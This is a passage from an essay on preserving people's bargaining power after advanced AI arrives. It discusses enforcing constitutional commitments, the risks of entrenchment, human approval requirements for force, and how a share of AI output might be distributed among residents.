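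A constitution still needs an enforcer. The controllers could agree to these terms while they needed the residents and ignore them afterwards. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI system, whose concern for people then matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might allow people to make strongly binding, indefinite commitments. Engineers might, for instance, build a police system that refused unlawful orders from anyone, including the ministers who owned it. The same paper warns that rulers could use AI to lock in their own views, because AI supporters, unlike human ones, can be made permanently loyal.

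Entrenchment can also preserve a mistake. The framers of the US Constitution protected the import of slaves from being ended by amendment before 1808. If Massachusetts had built its 1892 school rules into machines that nobody could alter, children like John Watson might still be shut out.

Entrenching sources of bargaining power may be safer than relying on promises. A law could require human officers to approve any use of force, or give residents ownership of land and power stations. The controllers would then still lose something when people refused to cooperate, and Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to impose such losses. But people who can shut down a power station can also cut off a hospital's electricity. Countries that kept humans in these jobs might also fall behind rivals that did not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless governments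 coordinate.

An early bargain would also favour people who have power now. Workers and voters could insist on a share of AI's output proportional to their past wages, which would give Lena an income and leave Anna with nothing. They could avoid this by giving everyone who lives in the country the same basic share, and more to people who need care, but they would have to want to include Anna. The cotton farmer in Mali would still get nothing, because he does not live in the country and has no vote on the terms.
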